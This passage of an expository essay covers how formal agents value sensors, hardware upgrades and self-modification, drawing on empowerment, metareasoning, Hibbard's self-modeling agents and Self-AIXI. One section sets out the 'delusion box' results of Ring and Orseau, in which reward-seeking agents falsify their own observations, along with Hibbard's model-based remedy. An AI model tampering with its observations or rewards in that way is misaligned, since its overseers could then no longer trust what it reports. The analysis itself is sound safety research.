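Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to design sensors without giving the agent a task. Their simulated agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the center and could stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points around the agent and reported which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm selected sensor layouts for high four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each sampling point. When the agent started within 11 cells of the source, the best layouts were compact clusters that roughly located the source. When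 it started farther away, the best layouts were arcs that gave only the source's direction. When the researchers evolved actuators instead, many different designs did equally well.

Empowerment can also produce useful behavior. In another experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent that pushed a cart left or right to maximize empowerment kept a pole balanced on it, although nobody had given it that task. They admit that the measure would mislead an agent whose goal was to let the pole fall to the right, but reply that an upright pole is still the better starting point because an agent can easily let it fall but can't easily raise it again. This defense is reasonable if the goal is unknown, but once the agent has a goal, empowerment can give the wrong answer. The longer legs add 0.92 bits of empowerment wherever the goal is, yet a robot 2 squares from its goal does worse if it stops to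 fit them.

A more serious problem is that empowerment gives no value to information about things the agent can't influence. The weather forecast was worth $0.25 to the bettor but adds nothing to the bettor's empowerment. In Hibbard's first world, sensor o doubles the agent's score from 0.5 to 1.00, but the agent's actions have no effect on s, r or v, so observing them accurately gives an empowerment of 0 bits. Empowerment can also reward useless devices. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has taken and can therefore distinguish every possible sequence of actions. For the robot in the corridor, a log of its last four actions would distinguish 3⁴ = 81 sequences and score 6.34 bits, more than either pair of legs provides, even though the log adds nothing to the robot's history.

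### A device that falsifies observations

The value of a sensor also depends on whether the agent's utility comes from its observations or from the state of the world. The parcel robot's utility comes from the observation "parcel". Suppose it can use its first step to fit a device that makes every later observation "parcel". Fitting the device is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and looking with the camera is worth 0.72, so the robot fits the device and never opens a door.

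Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call such a device a delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent and applies a function d to each observation, and the agent chooses d as part of its action. They consider four kinds of ideal agent and argue that three would use the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is a reward contained in its observations, would set the reward to its maximum.
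- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a pattern of observations, would produce that pattern directly.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, would make its observations easy to predict.

The fourth is a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers histories to which its environment model assigned low probability. It would not use the box consistently, because it can learn more from the world outside than from its own program.

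Ring and Orseau also calculate how confident the reinforcement-learning agent can be that the box exists before it is certain to use it. If its average reward without the box is r, it will use the box when it gives the box's existence a probability above 1 / (2 − r), and it may do so at a lower probability. With r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

Blackwell's theorem compares sensors for a fixed utility that depends on the state and the action. For such a utility, a device that always shows "parcel" can never be better than the camera, because it is a garbling of every sensor, since anyone can imitate it by ignoring the sensor and writing "parcel". The device can be better here because the utility depends on the observation itself, so changing the sensor also changes the payoffs, much as learning the villain's name changed the reader's enjoyment of the novel.

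Hibbard's remedy is a model-based utility function. The agent first learns a model q of the environment from its history, then uses the model to estimate the hidden states and takes its utility from those:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), with the sum over all sequences z of hidden states.

A parcel robot of this kind would base its score on the probability that it actually has the parcel. If it knows that the device prints "parcel" whether or not it has one, the printed word doesn't raise that probability, and the robot has no reason to install the device.

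Hibbard's first world includes a delusion box. When the agent sets the action variable b to true, values it has chosen replace the readings of both sensors. But the agent earns utility by guessing r, and its expected score is the probability of whichever value of r it considers more likely. It needs accurate readings to raise that probability, and Hibbard proves that it therefore never sets b to true. An agent that maximized empowerment would set b to true, because it could then produce any of four combinations of readings, which gives 2 bits of empowerment, compared with 0 bits for the unaltered sensors.

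The proof covers this one example, and Hibbard doesn't claim to have shown that all agents with model-based utility functions avoid delusion. Before the agent has learned its model, the designer must describe what the agent should care about, and that description may not match anything in the model. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that model errors cause serious failures much simpler than delusion, and gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

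An agent with an accurate model has a reason to observe only while it can't fully predict the world. Hibbard notes that if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it, further observations have no extra value. In his first world, replacing 0.99 with 1 would let an agent that knew s, r and v predict r forever, so installing a sensor would be worth 9.0 and doing without one 10.0. With the original 0.99, an agent that knows all three variables and then loses both sensors is still right about 96% of the time seven steps later, and about 72% of the time after seventy. It has little reason to hurry a repair at first, but the sensors become more valuable as its knowledge goes out of date.

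## Why does the standard formula put no value on extra computing power?

The parcel robot has two steps to find the parcel, and its best plan is to look with the camera and then open the door the camera indicates. Suppose its action set A also contains "fit the faster processor", which takes one step. Afterwards the robot has one step left and no information about where the parcel is, so it picks a door at random and succeeds half the time. Under the recursion, fitting the processor is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same as standing still for one step. Looking is worth 0.72, and opening a door at once is worth 0.5.

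The figure would be the same for a processor a million times as fast, because neither u(h) nor ρ(o | ha) depends on how quickly the agent computes. Installing the processor has the same value as wasting a step, unless it has some side effect, such as draining the battery.

### Ideal and limited agents

For an ideal agent, 0.45 is the right answer, because the agent already finds the exact maximum over A at every step. Extra computing power therefore cannot improve its choice of action.

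An agent with limited computing power could gain from the processor. Suppose the robot only has time to search one step ahead. It sees that opening a door yields the parcel half the time and that looking yields nothing, so it opens a door and gets 0.5 on average. With a processor fast enough to search two steps ahead, it would look first and get 0.72. The processor would therefore be worth 0.22 to the robot if it were fitted for free before the first step. The camera reading was also worth 0.22, but this robot gets that value only if it has the faster processor, because it never uses its camera when it can't plan two steps ahead.

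But the robot can't work out the 0.22 without knowing the 0.72, which is the result of the two-step search it has no time to do. If it had time, it would already know to look first and wouldn't need the new processor for this decision. Hibbard describes this problem in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*. An agent using its limited resources to approximate its values can't also use them to compute what it would conclude with more. It could simulate the better machine slowly, but Hibbard points out that "the environment will not wait".

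### Hibbard's proof that an ideal agent keeps its policy

Hibbard's 2012 proposition gives the ideal agent's side of this in exact form. He lets a policy choose its own replacement, so that π(h) is a pair (a′, π′): the action to take after history h and the policy to use from then on. The value of a policy is then

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where (a′, π′) = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao), with the sum over all o in O

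After every history, the agent π* chooses the pair (a, π) with the highest v(π, ha). If keeping π* is among the best choices, it keeps π*. Hibbard breaks ties this way because a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort.

Suppose, for contradiction, that after some history h, π* takes action a′ and switches to a different policy π′. Because of the rule for ties, v(π′, ha′) must be strictly greater than v(π*, ha′). Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities, so π′ must be worth more than π* after at least one observation o, which gives a history h′. The utility u(h′) and the discount factor γ are the same for both policies, so π′ must choose a better pair at h′ than π* does. But π* can choose any pair that π′ can, and by definition it chooses the best one at every history. This is a contradiction, so π* never switches.

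The proof needs several assumptions, and an upgrade can break most of them:

- **Adequate resources.** Hibbard added this assumption when he restated the proposition in 2014. The last step of the proof requires π* to find the best pair exactly. The robot that searches one step ahead doesn't, and it would gain 0.22 by switching to the policy "look, then open the indicated door".
- **No access from the environment.** A robot that opens its own casing to replace its processor could damage its program, much as the robot in the corridor damaged its memory board.
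- **A constant discount factor.** The factor γ cancels only if it is the same on both sides. If the agent discounts by the second and a new processor halves the length of each step, a factor of 0.9 per step becomes about 0.95.

The proposition also compares only policies. A faster processor that runs the same program and gets the same answers leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent has not modified itself in Hibbard's sense. He notes that in the earlier models by Schmidhuber and by Orseau and Ring, the agent rewrites its program but the hardware that runs it cannot be changed.

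*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removes the rule for ties. It proves that if an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function, any policy it switches to will still act optimally by that utility function. The paper mentions that some changes could be useful because they reduce computation time while leaving behavior essentially the same. But in its model, neither observations nor utility depend on such changes, so a change that only saves time has the same value as no change. The agent may accept or refuse a faster processor, and it may equally accept a slower one that gives the same answers.

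*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee from Everitt and colleagues fails for agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have an inaccurate environment model, use the wrong discount factor or have slightly wrong goals. For these agents, the ability to self-modify can make performance deteriorate exponentially. The agents that most need an upgrade therefore can't rely on the guarantee to keep them from choosing a bad one.

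Hibbard also considers improving the agent's environment model. Suppose a robot believes that its camera is right 80% of the time. If it uses that belief to evaluate a policy based on some other figure, that policy can't score higher than its current one, even if the other figure is correct. Hibbard concludes that an agent can't evaluate a better model using its existing model's predictions, and must learn the better model from its history. He later proposed that agents also learn the value of extra resources from their history.

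### Environments that do not wait

In the usual framework, the environment stops while the agent computes. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers call this "locally synchronous" in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. Neither side can detect how long the other took, so an agent doesn't know whether its latest observation took a second or a billion years to produce.

They replace the Turing machines of Hutter's model with Moore machines, which have a finite number of internal states and must read one symbol and produce one symbol at every tick of a shared clock. The agent's output at one tick is the environment's input at the next, and vice versa. An agent can still spread a long calculation over many ticks, but its outputs keep affecting the environment in the meantime. For example, a robot driving toward a wall keeps moving while it works out whether to brake.

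This makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues call it adaptation when an agent finds a better action for the same situation, and self-improvement when it finds the same action sooner. The usual framework can represent only adaptation.

Suppose a correct answer has utility 1, the discount factor is 0.9 per tick, and a robot needs four ticks to find the answer with its old processor or two with a new one. If the environment pauses while the robot computes, the robot answers at the same step with either processor, so the new one adds no value. If the environment keeps running, the answer is worth 0.9² = 0.81 with the new processor and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 with the old one, a gain of 0.15.

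We can now treat the processor like the longer legs in the earlier example. If fitting it takes one tick, the answer arrives after three ticks and is worth 0.73, so the robot should fit it. If fitting it takes two ticks, the robot gains nothing. But if the robot has an endless series of such problems, each starting when the previous one ends, the total value is 1.91 with the old processor and 4.26 with the new one. Fitting the new processor is then worthwhile if it takes at most seven ticks.

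Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a small simulation to see what larger agents gain. They generated 500 random environments, each with five states, four possible inputs and six possible outputs, and gave each environment state a random score from 0 to 10. For each agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents and ran every agent in every environment for 100 steps. An agent's loss in an environment was how far its average score fell below the best score any agent achieved there. They looked for the agent with the smallest worst-case loss across all the environments. That loss fell as they added states, but each extra state helped less than the one before.

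They describe the result as preliminary, and it is weak evidence about processors, because extra states give an agent more memory and a more complicated program but still only one output per tick. The shrinking gains may also come partly from the sampling. With six possible observations and four possible actions, there are only 65,536 different two-state agents with a given starting state, so 100,000 random draws include most of them. There are about 10⁴⁸ eight-state agents, and the best of those was almost certainly not in the sample. An agent in this model also keeps the same set of states for its whole life, so a designer can use the model to compare a small agent with a large one, but not to describe an agent that enlarges itself.

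The same issue arises in measuring intelligence. A well-known formal measure adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that this measure gives two agents the same score if they choose the same actions, even if one needs infinitely more computation. They prefer tests that treat the agent as choosing "pass" until it has decided, because each environment then imposes its own penalty for slowness. They reject the simpler idea of adjusting an agent's score for the resources it uses, since an agent could then do well by acting extremely fast and at random.

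### Computations as actions

If the world changes while an agent thinks, the agent has to choose when to think. The study of such choices, called metareasoning, provides the main reply to Hibbard's objection. An agent may be able to estimate the value of a computation without knowing its result, just as the parcel robot could value a camera reading before it knew what the camera would show.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to work by Matheson and by I. J. Good in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it around 1990 into a theory of sequences of computations, which they used to control a program that played the board game Othello. In the version that Hay and colleagues study, the agent can run a computation at a cost c or stop and act. Its value is the expectation of

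(the estimated utility of the best action when it stops) − c · N,

where N is the number of computations it has run.

One of their examples can be restated as a choice between two routes. The known route succeeds half the time. The new route succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the robot considers these equally likely, so it has no reason to prefer either route. It can simulate a trip along the new route, and the simulated trip succeeds with the route's true probability. After a simulated success, the robot raises its estimate for the new route to 5/9 and takes it. After a simulated failure, it takes the known route. Before running the simulation, it expects to succeed with probability ½ × 5/9 + ½ × ½ = 0.528, compared with 0.5 if it doesn't simulate. The simulation is worth 0.028, minus the value of the resources it uses.

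This lets us calculate the value of a processor. Suppose that running a simulation on the old processor uses time and electricity worth 0.03. The robot shouldn't run any simulations, and its choice of route is worth 0.5. If a new processor halves that figure to 0.015, one simulation is worthwhile and the choice is worth 0.513. The new processor is therefore worth 0.013 for each choice of this kind, and the robot can calculate this without knowing how the simulation would turn out.

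Hay and colleagues also prove limits on how much computing is worthwhile for an agent. Suppose one option has a known value and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best policy then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the amount each simulation subtracts from the agent's payoff. The limit is 22 simulations when c is 0.01 and 47 when c is 0.005.

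*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) defines the value of a faster computer as the highest expected utility the agent can get with it minus the highest it can get with its present one. In this model the agent chooses a program instead of an action, and its utility can depend on how long the program runs.

Halpern and Pass describe a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. If the agent's machine can test 2²⁰ combinations before a deadline, its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth $0.95. We can use their definition to calculate the value of faster machines. A machine twice as fast adds another $0.95, and one 2²⁰ times as fast is certain to open the safe, which adds almost $1,000,000. Halpern and Pass themselves ask what it's worth to learn the first 20 digits. The usual calculation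 of the value of information gives 0, because the digits don't change the probability of any secret. In their model, the digits are worth almost $1,000,000, because they leave only 2²⁰ combinations, which the machine can test before the deadline.

Such a model requires an agent that is uncertain about facts an ideal agent would know. An ideal agent knows whether 1,000,003 is prime, since this follows from arithmetic, but a limited agent may not. Halpern and Pass therefore include "impossible" states in which a prime number isn't prime or a program finishes sooner than it really does. The agent assigns probabilities to these states and uses them to predict how fast and how accurate each program will be. Halpern, Pass and Seeman conclude in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) that once computation is part of the decision problem, the ordinary definition of the value of information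 can give a positive value to buying a more powerful computer.

### The cost of estimating

Making these estimates also takes computation. To value one simulated trip, the robot had to consider both possible results and what it would do after each, which could easily take longer than running the simulation. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model leaves out the computation needed to calculate the probability that a program will finish in time.

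*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) studies the problem in a world that keeps changing while the agent plans. A drone must work against gravity while it plans, and a Mars rover that plans for too long may be caught in a sandstorm. The model combines the state of the world with the state of the agent's planner. At each step the agent either acts on its current plan or lets the planner run for another step, during which the world changes as it would if the agent did nothing. The penalties for acting and for thinking are in the same units, so the agent can compare them.

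In principle the agent can solve this combined problem exactly, and doing so is at most polynomially harder than solving the original one. But it is still harder, and the agent now has to divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan. That is another metareasoning problem, which also takes time to solve, and so on without end. Lin adds that the agent may have to run the planner to completion to set up the combined problem, and by then it would already have the plan. The agent must also know in advance how the planner will progress.

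Lin stops the regress with a shortcut called the meta-myopic assumption. When the agent considers whether to think for one more step, it assumes that it will never think again afterwards, so it only has to estimate how much one step of planning would improve its plan. It repeats the estimate at every step, so in practice it can go on thinking. Agents that used this shortcut did well on several simulated tasks, particularly where there was much to gain from choosing when to think.

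Hay and colleagues show that a similar shortcut tends to make an agent stop computing too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind. In the example of the two routes, suppose the first simulated trip succeeds. If a second one fails, the evidence cancels out and the routes are equal again, so no single further simulation can make the robot prefer the known route. The shortcut therefore values another simulation at 0, even if it uses no resources, although several more could reveal that the new route is the bad one.

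The error is worse for an upgrade. An agent that assumes it will never think again also assumes it will never use a new processor, so it will never take a step to install one. The shortcut that stops the regress removes the value the agent was trying to estimate. *Learning to select computations* (2017) fully defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of everything it computes along the way. An upgrade needs a definition of this kind because it helps the agent only through later computations.

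The agent can avoid much of this effort by estimating from general experience instead of analyzing each case. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes a system, applied in a high-stakes area of medicine, that decided how much effort to spend before acting by using incomplete descriptions of how well its problem-solving methods perform. A rough rule such as "twice the speed halves the time" takes almost no time to apply, and it is useful even if it isn't optimal, as long as its benefit outweighs the effort of applying it.

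Whether estimating an upgrade's value is worthwhile depends on how often the agent can use the upgrade. The robot needs four ticks to find an answer, or two with a new processor that takes one tick to fit. If it spends another tick deciding whether to fit the processor, the answer arrives after four ticks, just as it would with the old one. With an endless series of such problems, the same tick of deliberation reduces the total discounted reward from 3.84 to 3.45, which is still far above the 1.91 that the robot gets with its old processor. The regress rules out calculating an upgrade's value perfectly, but a rough estimate can still be worthwhile when the agent will use the upgrade many times.

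### Expecting better decisions without predicting them

A rough rule of this kind is a claim about a stronger reasoner that doesn't require reproducing its reasoning. Researchers call the general problem of reasoning about a stronger reasoner Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about minds greater than his own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did.

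Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect strong ones. *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how it searched through possible games, which justified an abstract belief that its search was directed at winning. The article treats a decision to think for another minute as a case of the same problem. A chess player can't know what its next minute of thought will produce, but it needs some confidence that the result will help it win.

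The value recursion cannot represent such a belief. Demski and Garrabrant explain that standard Bayesian decision theory assumes the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly what its future self will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares criticize expected utility maximization on similar grounds. They review agents that instead use formal proofs to reason about their successors, which they considered the best model then available, although they thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs.

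An agent also needs some reason to trust a stronger successor. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents that trust their future selves without reason will put off a task forever, because they can always do it later. A robot that reasoned this way could keep installing faster processors and never do its task, such as opening a door.

The parcel robot may have good reason to trust the faster processor. It knows that a two-step search considers everything a one-step search does, plus what the robot could do next, so it can expect better decisions without knowing which action the processor would lead it to choose. But it doesn't know how much better they would be. In the series of problems above, the processor was worth fitting if that took seven ticks but not if it took eight, and the robot can't tell whether fitting is worthwhile without some measure of the improvement.

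## Can an agent learn the value of an upgrade from its own past?

An agent that has upgraded its hardware before has some evidence about what the next upgrade will do. Hibbard (2015), in an email, quotes an example from Benja Fallenstein. Suppose an agent's average score has risen significantly after every upgrade to its computing hardware. Its environment model may be far too limited to simulate a world that contains the agent itself, but the model can still predict that more hardware will probably raise the score again.

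Fallenstein was describing the self-modeling agent, which Hibbard had proposed in 2014 in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*. An agent with limited resources can't calculate what it would conclude with more of them. The self-modeling agent instead works out what value followed each of its past actions, learns to predict those values, and uses its predictions to choose its next action.

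### From past utilities to predicted values

The agent begins by scoring its past. For the action it took at step i, it adds up the utilities from step i to the present step t, with the usual discount for later ones:

ovₜ(i) = (Σ γ^(j−i) · u(hⱼ)) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), with the sum over j from i to t

Here hⱼ is the history up to step j, and ov stands for "observed value". The sum covers fewer steps for a recent action than for an old one. The division corrects for this by scaling the sum up to what it would be if similar utilities continued forever.

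The agent then adds these values to its history as if it had observed them. Each observation oᵢ becomes a pair, o′ᵢ = (oᵢ, ovₜ(i)), and the enlarged history is h′ₜ = (a₁, o′₁, …, aₜ, o′ₜ).

Next, the agent looks for the program that best explains the enlarged history:

q = the program that maximizes P(h′ₜ | q) · 2^(−|q|)

P(h′ₜ | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations and values in h′ₜ in response to the agent's actions, and |q| is the program's length in bits. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program ten bits longer would have to make the same observations 1,024 times as probable to do equally well. That is impossible because no probability exceeds 1,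 so a short record favors simpler programs.

AIXI averages over many programs, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the best one, q. Since q has to account for the values as well as the observations, part of it is a self-model that predicts the agent's own performance.

The agent uses q to predict the value that will follow each possible next action a:

v(hₜa) = Σ r · ρ(ovₜ(t+1) = r | h′ₜa), with the sum over all possible values r

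The agent takes the action with the highest v(hₜa). For example, if q gives a 75% chance that a value of 1.8 will follow an action and a 25% chance that 1.4 will, that action is worth 1.7.

This last formula assumes nothing about what the agent will be like in the future. The ordinary recursion goes through everything the agent might later do and observe, so it needs the agent's later action set A, observation set O and environment model, and it assumes the agent will always find the maximum. The self-modeling agent instead predicts a single number for each possible next action. Past values of that number depended on the hardware the agent had at the time, so the agent can value an action that will make it compute faster without describing how it will then think. In a longer version of the proposal, Hibbard also lets A and O grow, and translates old actions and observations into the enlarged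 sets so that the agent can still use its record after it gains a new sensor or actuator.

Hibbard argues that an agent can model itself without needing an endless series of models within models, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself and doesn't have to contain an exact copy.

Hibbard also restricts q to programs with fixed memory and loops whose length is set before they start. Such programs always finish, so the agent can find the best one in finite time, but the search takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the history. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he conceded that any practical implementation would have to use approximations, and that his discussion of how to compute them was "not very deep".

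### A memory upgrade at step 2

Suppose a robot has acted for four steps with a discount factor of 0.5. It worked at steps 1, 3 and 4, and installed extra memory at step 2. Its utilities were 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. For the installation, the discounted sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.0, and dividing by 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 gives 1.14. The other values follow in the same way:

| Step | Action | Utility | Observed value |
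|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 2 | install memory | 0.4 | 1.14 |
| 3 | work | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | work | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A robot that earned 0.4 at every step forever would have a value of 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The installation scores 0.34 more than that, as it should. But the work at step 1 also scores 0.16 more, although it contributed nothing to the improvement, because the formula credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, whether or not the action caused them.

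The table also makes the installation look worse than ordinary work. The three working steps have an average value of 1.39, so a robot that averaged the values for each action would always work and never install anything. To avoid this mistake, the program q has to take into account that work was worth less before the installation than after it.

A longer record makes this easier. If the robot had installed the memory at step 10 and kept working for a long time afterwards, the first few steps would have values very close to 0.8. The values would then climb to 1.0 at step 9, 1.2 at step 10 and 1.6 from step 11 onward. The undeserved credit halves with each step back from the installation, so the early values are nearly what they would be without the memory. With a discount factor of 0.9, the credit would shrink by only a tenth per step, and the robot would need a much longer record for its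 early values to be as accurate.

The observed value of an upgrade also changes over time. Right after step 2, before the memory has helped, the installation is worth 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, the same as going without the memory. The value rises to 1.07 after step 3 and 1.14 after step 4, and approaches 1.2 if the robot keeps earning 0.8. The agent's scores are therefore least reliable for its latest upgrades, which may be most like the one it is considering.

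### Search depth in chess

Hibbard cites a study of chess programs by Ferreira (2013) as an example of learning how performance depends on computing resources. Ferreira ran the chess engine Houdini 1.5a at different search depths and converted its average scores into differences in Elo rating, the scale used to compare chess players. In the usual Elo formula, a player who scores 75% against an opponent is rated about 191 points above that opponent.

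Differences alone don't give a rating for any particular depth, so Ferreira needed to fix at least one point on the scale. He estimated the human rating that corresponds to a search depth of 20 plies (a ply is one move by one player) from the quality of play at the 2013 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship. The rating for every other depth followed from the differences.

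Hibbard argues that someone who knows this relation can predict how well an improved chess program will play before anyone builds it, without knowing any of the moves it would make. The prediction therefore provides the measure of improvement that the parcel robot lacked.

The experiment also found diminishing returns from deeper search, so an agent that had upgraded a few times and expected the same gain from every further upgrade would overestimate the later gains. To estimate the value of a faster processor, the agent would also need to know how much deeper the processor would let it search. If each extra ply triples the work, a processor three times as fast adds only one ply.

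Ferreira was in a much better position to learn than Hibbard's agent is. He could repeat the games with the same engine at any depth he chose, keeping everything else the same. The agent has only one history, in which it may have upgraded twice while its tasks and surroundings were also changing.

### Upgrades unlike any in the record

In the four-step example, the robot has installed one memory board and is considering a second. The first board raised its utility from 0.4 to 0.8, and here are two rules that fit this record. One is that only the first board helps. The other is that each board cuts the gap between the robot's utility and the maximum of 1 to a third of its size. Under the first rule, installing another board is worth 1.6, the same as continuing to work. Under the second, the robot would earn 0.8 during the installation and 0.93 on the next step, so the installation is worth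 1.73.

The record can't show which rule is right, so the robot will use whichever makes the shorter program. Which program is shorter depends on the programming language as well as on the world. For a new kind of device, such as the robot's first radio, the formula for v(hₜa) still produces a number, because q assigns some probability to every value after every action. But that number may reflect little more than how q happens to treat cases that aren't in the record.

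An agent can add to its own record of upgrades by watching other agents. Hibbard argues that because the agent prefers shorter programs, it will tend to find one explanation that covers both its own improvements and those it has observed in others. If a warehouse robot has seen three similar robots work faster after fitting a new processor, it has evidence about that processor before fitting one itself. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the robots are, since a robot whose work is limited by slow wheels would gain little from a processor that helped the others.

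In MIRI's interview, Hibbard calls the self-modeling agent a formal counterpart of DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. That program also learns a function v(ha), using the latest screen image to predict the game score after an action. It had no advance knowledge of the games except that it should get a high score, so its success is good evidence that an agent can learn values from experience. But the program could replay a game as often as it needed to, and an agent won't usually install the same processor hundreds of times.

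### Correlation mistaken for cause

Suppose the robot's owner adds memory only when moving the robot to an easier warehouse, where it would earn 0.8 with or without the memory. The utilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8) and the observed values are the same as before. A program in which the memory causes the improvement fits the record exactly, and so does one in which the warehouse causes it. If the first program is shorter and the robot returns to its old warehouse, it will value another installation at about 1.2, although the true value is 0.8.

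More steps don't correct the mistake, because a hundred good steps after one installation are still only one trial of installing memory. The robot needs cases in which it installed memory while the warehouse stayed the same. It may never create such cases if it installs memory only when it has another reason to expect better results.

Hibbard's longer version includes a training stage that could provide such cases. Before the agent is free to choose its own actions, its designers force upgrades on it, and can also force damage and protective measures, so that it learns how these affect its values. If the designers choose the times at random, the upgrades won't be systematically connected with changes in the warehouse, so a difference in later values will be good evidence that the upgrades had an effect. Hibbard doesn't specify random timing, and without it the forced upgrades could be as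 misleading as the owner's. The training also covers only devices that the designers already have.

### Choosing one step ahead

The self-modeling agent compares only its possible next actions, but the value it predicts for each one includes the discounted utilities of all later steps. If past processor installations raised utility ten steps later, their observed values include that increase. The agent therefore avoids the fault of Lin's meta-myopic shortcut, under which an agent never installs a processor because it assumes it will never use one.

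The agent has more trouble with a plan it has never carried out. Suppose the robot earns 0.4 per step and could earn 1.0 per step with a new board. Fetching the board and then fitting it take one step each, and each step earns 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the whole plan is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.95, compared with 0.8 for going on as before. But suppose the robot has only ever fetched boards for other robots and then gone back to work. Fetching a board was then worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so the robot predicts 0.7, which is less than 0.8, and goes on as before. The ordinary recursion would find the plan if the environment model included the effects of both steps.

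The program q could in principle do some planning of its own. Hibbard suggests building parts of the value recursion into the programming language, so that a program can use them without becoming much longer. A program that used them might predict that fetching a board makes it possible to install it. Hibbard does not require the search to use these parts, because the agent may find better methods.

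### Self-AIXI

An agent that chooses one step ahead can, under certain conditions, do as well as one that plans. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proved this in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) for an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behavior instead of searching for the best behavior, as AIXI does.

Self-AIXI maintains two weighted mixtures. One contains possible environments, as in AIXI. The other contains possible policies, and gives more weight to those that have predicted the agent's own past actions well. The value of an action a is then

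Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a), with the sum over all policies π and environments ν

where ω(π | h) and w(ν | h) are the current weights and Q(π, ν, h, a) is the value of taking a in environment ν and following policy π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h, a). This choice is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what the mixture of policies predicted it would do. The agent then learns from the improved choice, so its next predictions of itself improve as well.

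According to the main theorem, the expected gap between the highest value any policy could achieve and the value Self-AIXI achieves shrinks to zero over time. Both values are calculated with the mixture of environments. The theorem assumes that this mixture includes the true environment and that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes of policies meet the second assumption.

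Catt and colleagues also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the expected loss of value after the worst action the agent could take next is less than 1/γ times the expected loss along the path it actually follows. With γ = 0.9, it must be less than about 1.11 times that loss. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

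The parcel robot illustrates why some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose it predicts that after looking with the camera it would open a door at random. It then values looking at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it opens a door straight away, which is worth 0.5. If it did look, it would choose the best next action and open the indicated door. But it never looks, so it may never find this out, however many parcels it fetches. It would start looking only if it thought it had at least a 60% chance of following the camera.

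An agent that has never installed a processor can be in the same position. It has no record of how it acts with one, and a poor guess can keep it from installing one and finding out.

Catt and colleagues also tested approximate versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two others. These results suggest that self-prediction may be a practical substitute for planning, but they don't show that an agent can use it to value an upgrade, because none of them concerns an agent that changes its own hardware. The theorem describes an ideal agent, which gains nothing from a faster processor.

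Hibbard has no comparable theorem for the self-modeling agent. He thinks its model of its values would probably be approximately accurate, but he expects any convergence to the true model to be far too slow to matter because the universe has so many possible states.

### When utility depends on the learned model

The agent's past values are only as reliable as the utilities used to compute them. If the agent has one of Hibbard's model-based utility functions, the definitions are circular. The observed values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the learned model, and the agent learns the model from a history that contains the observed values.

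In the 2015 paper, Hibbard avoids this circularity by using the model the agent had learned by step i − 1 to calculate the utilities of everything that followed its action at step i. The agent can compute that model without knowing the value it is about to calculate, and the action can't change the model used to score its results.

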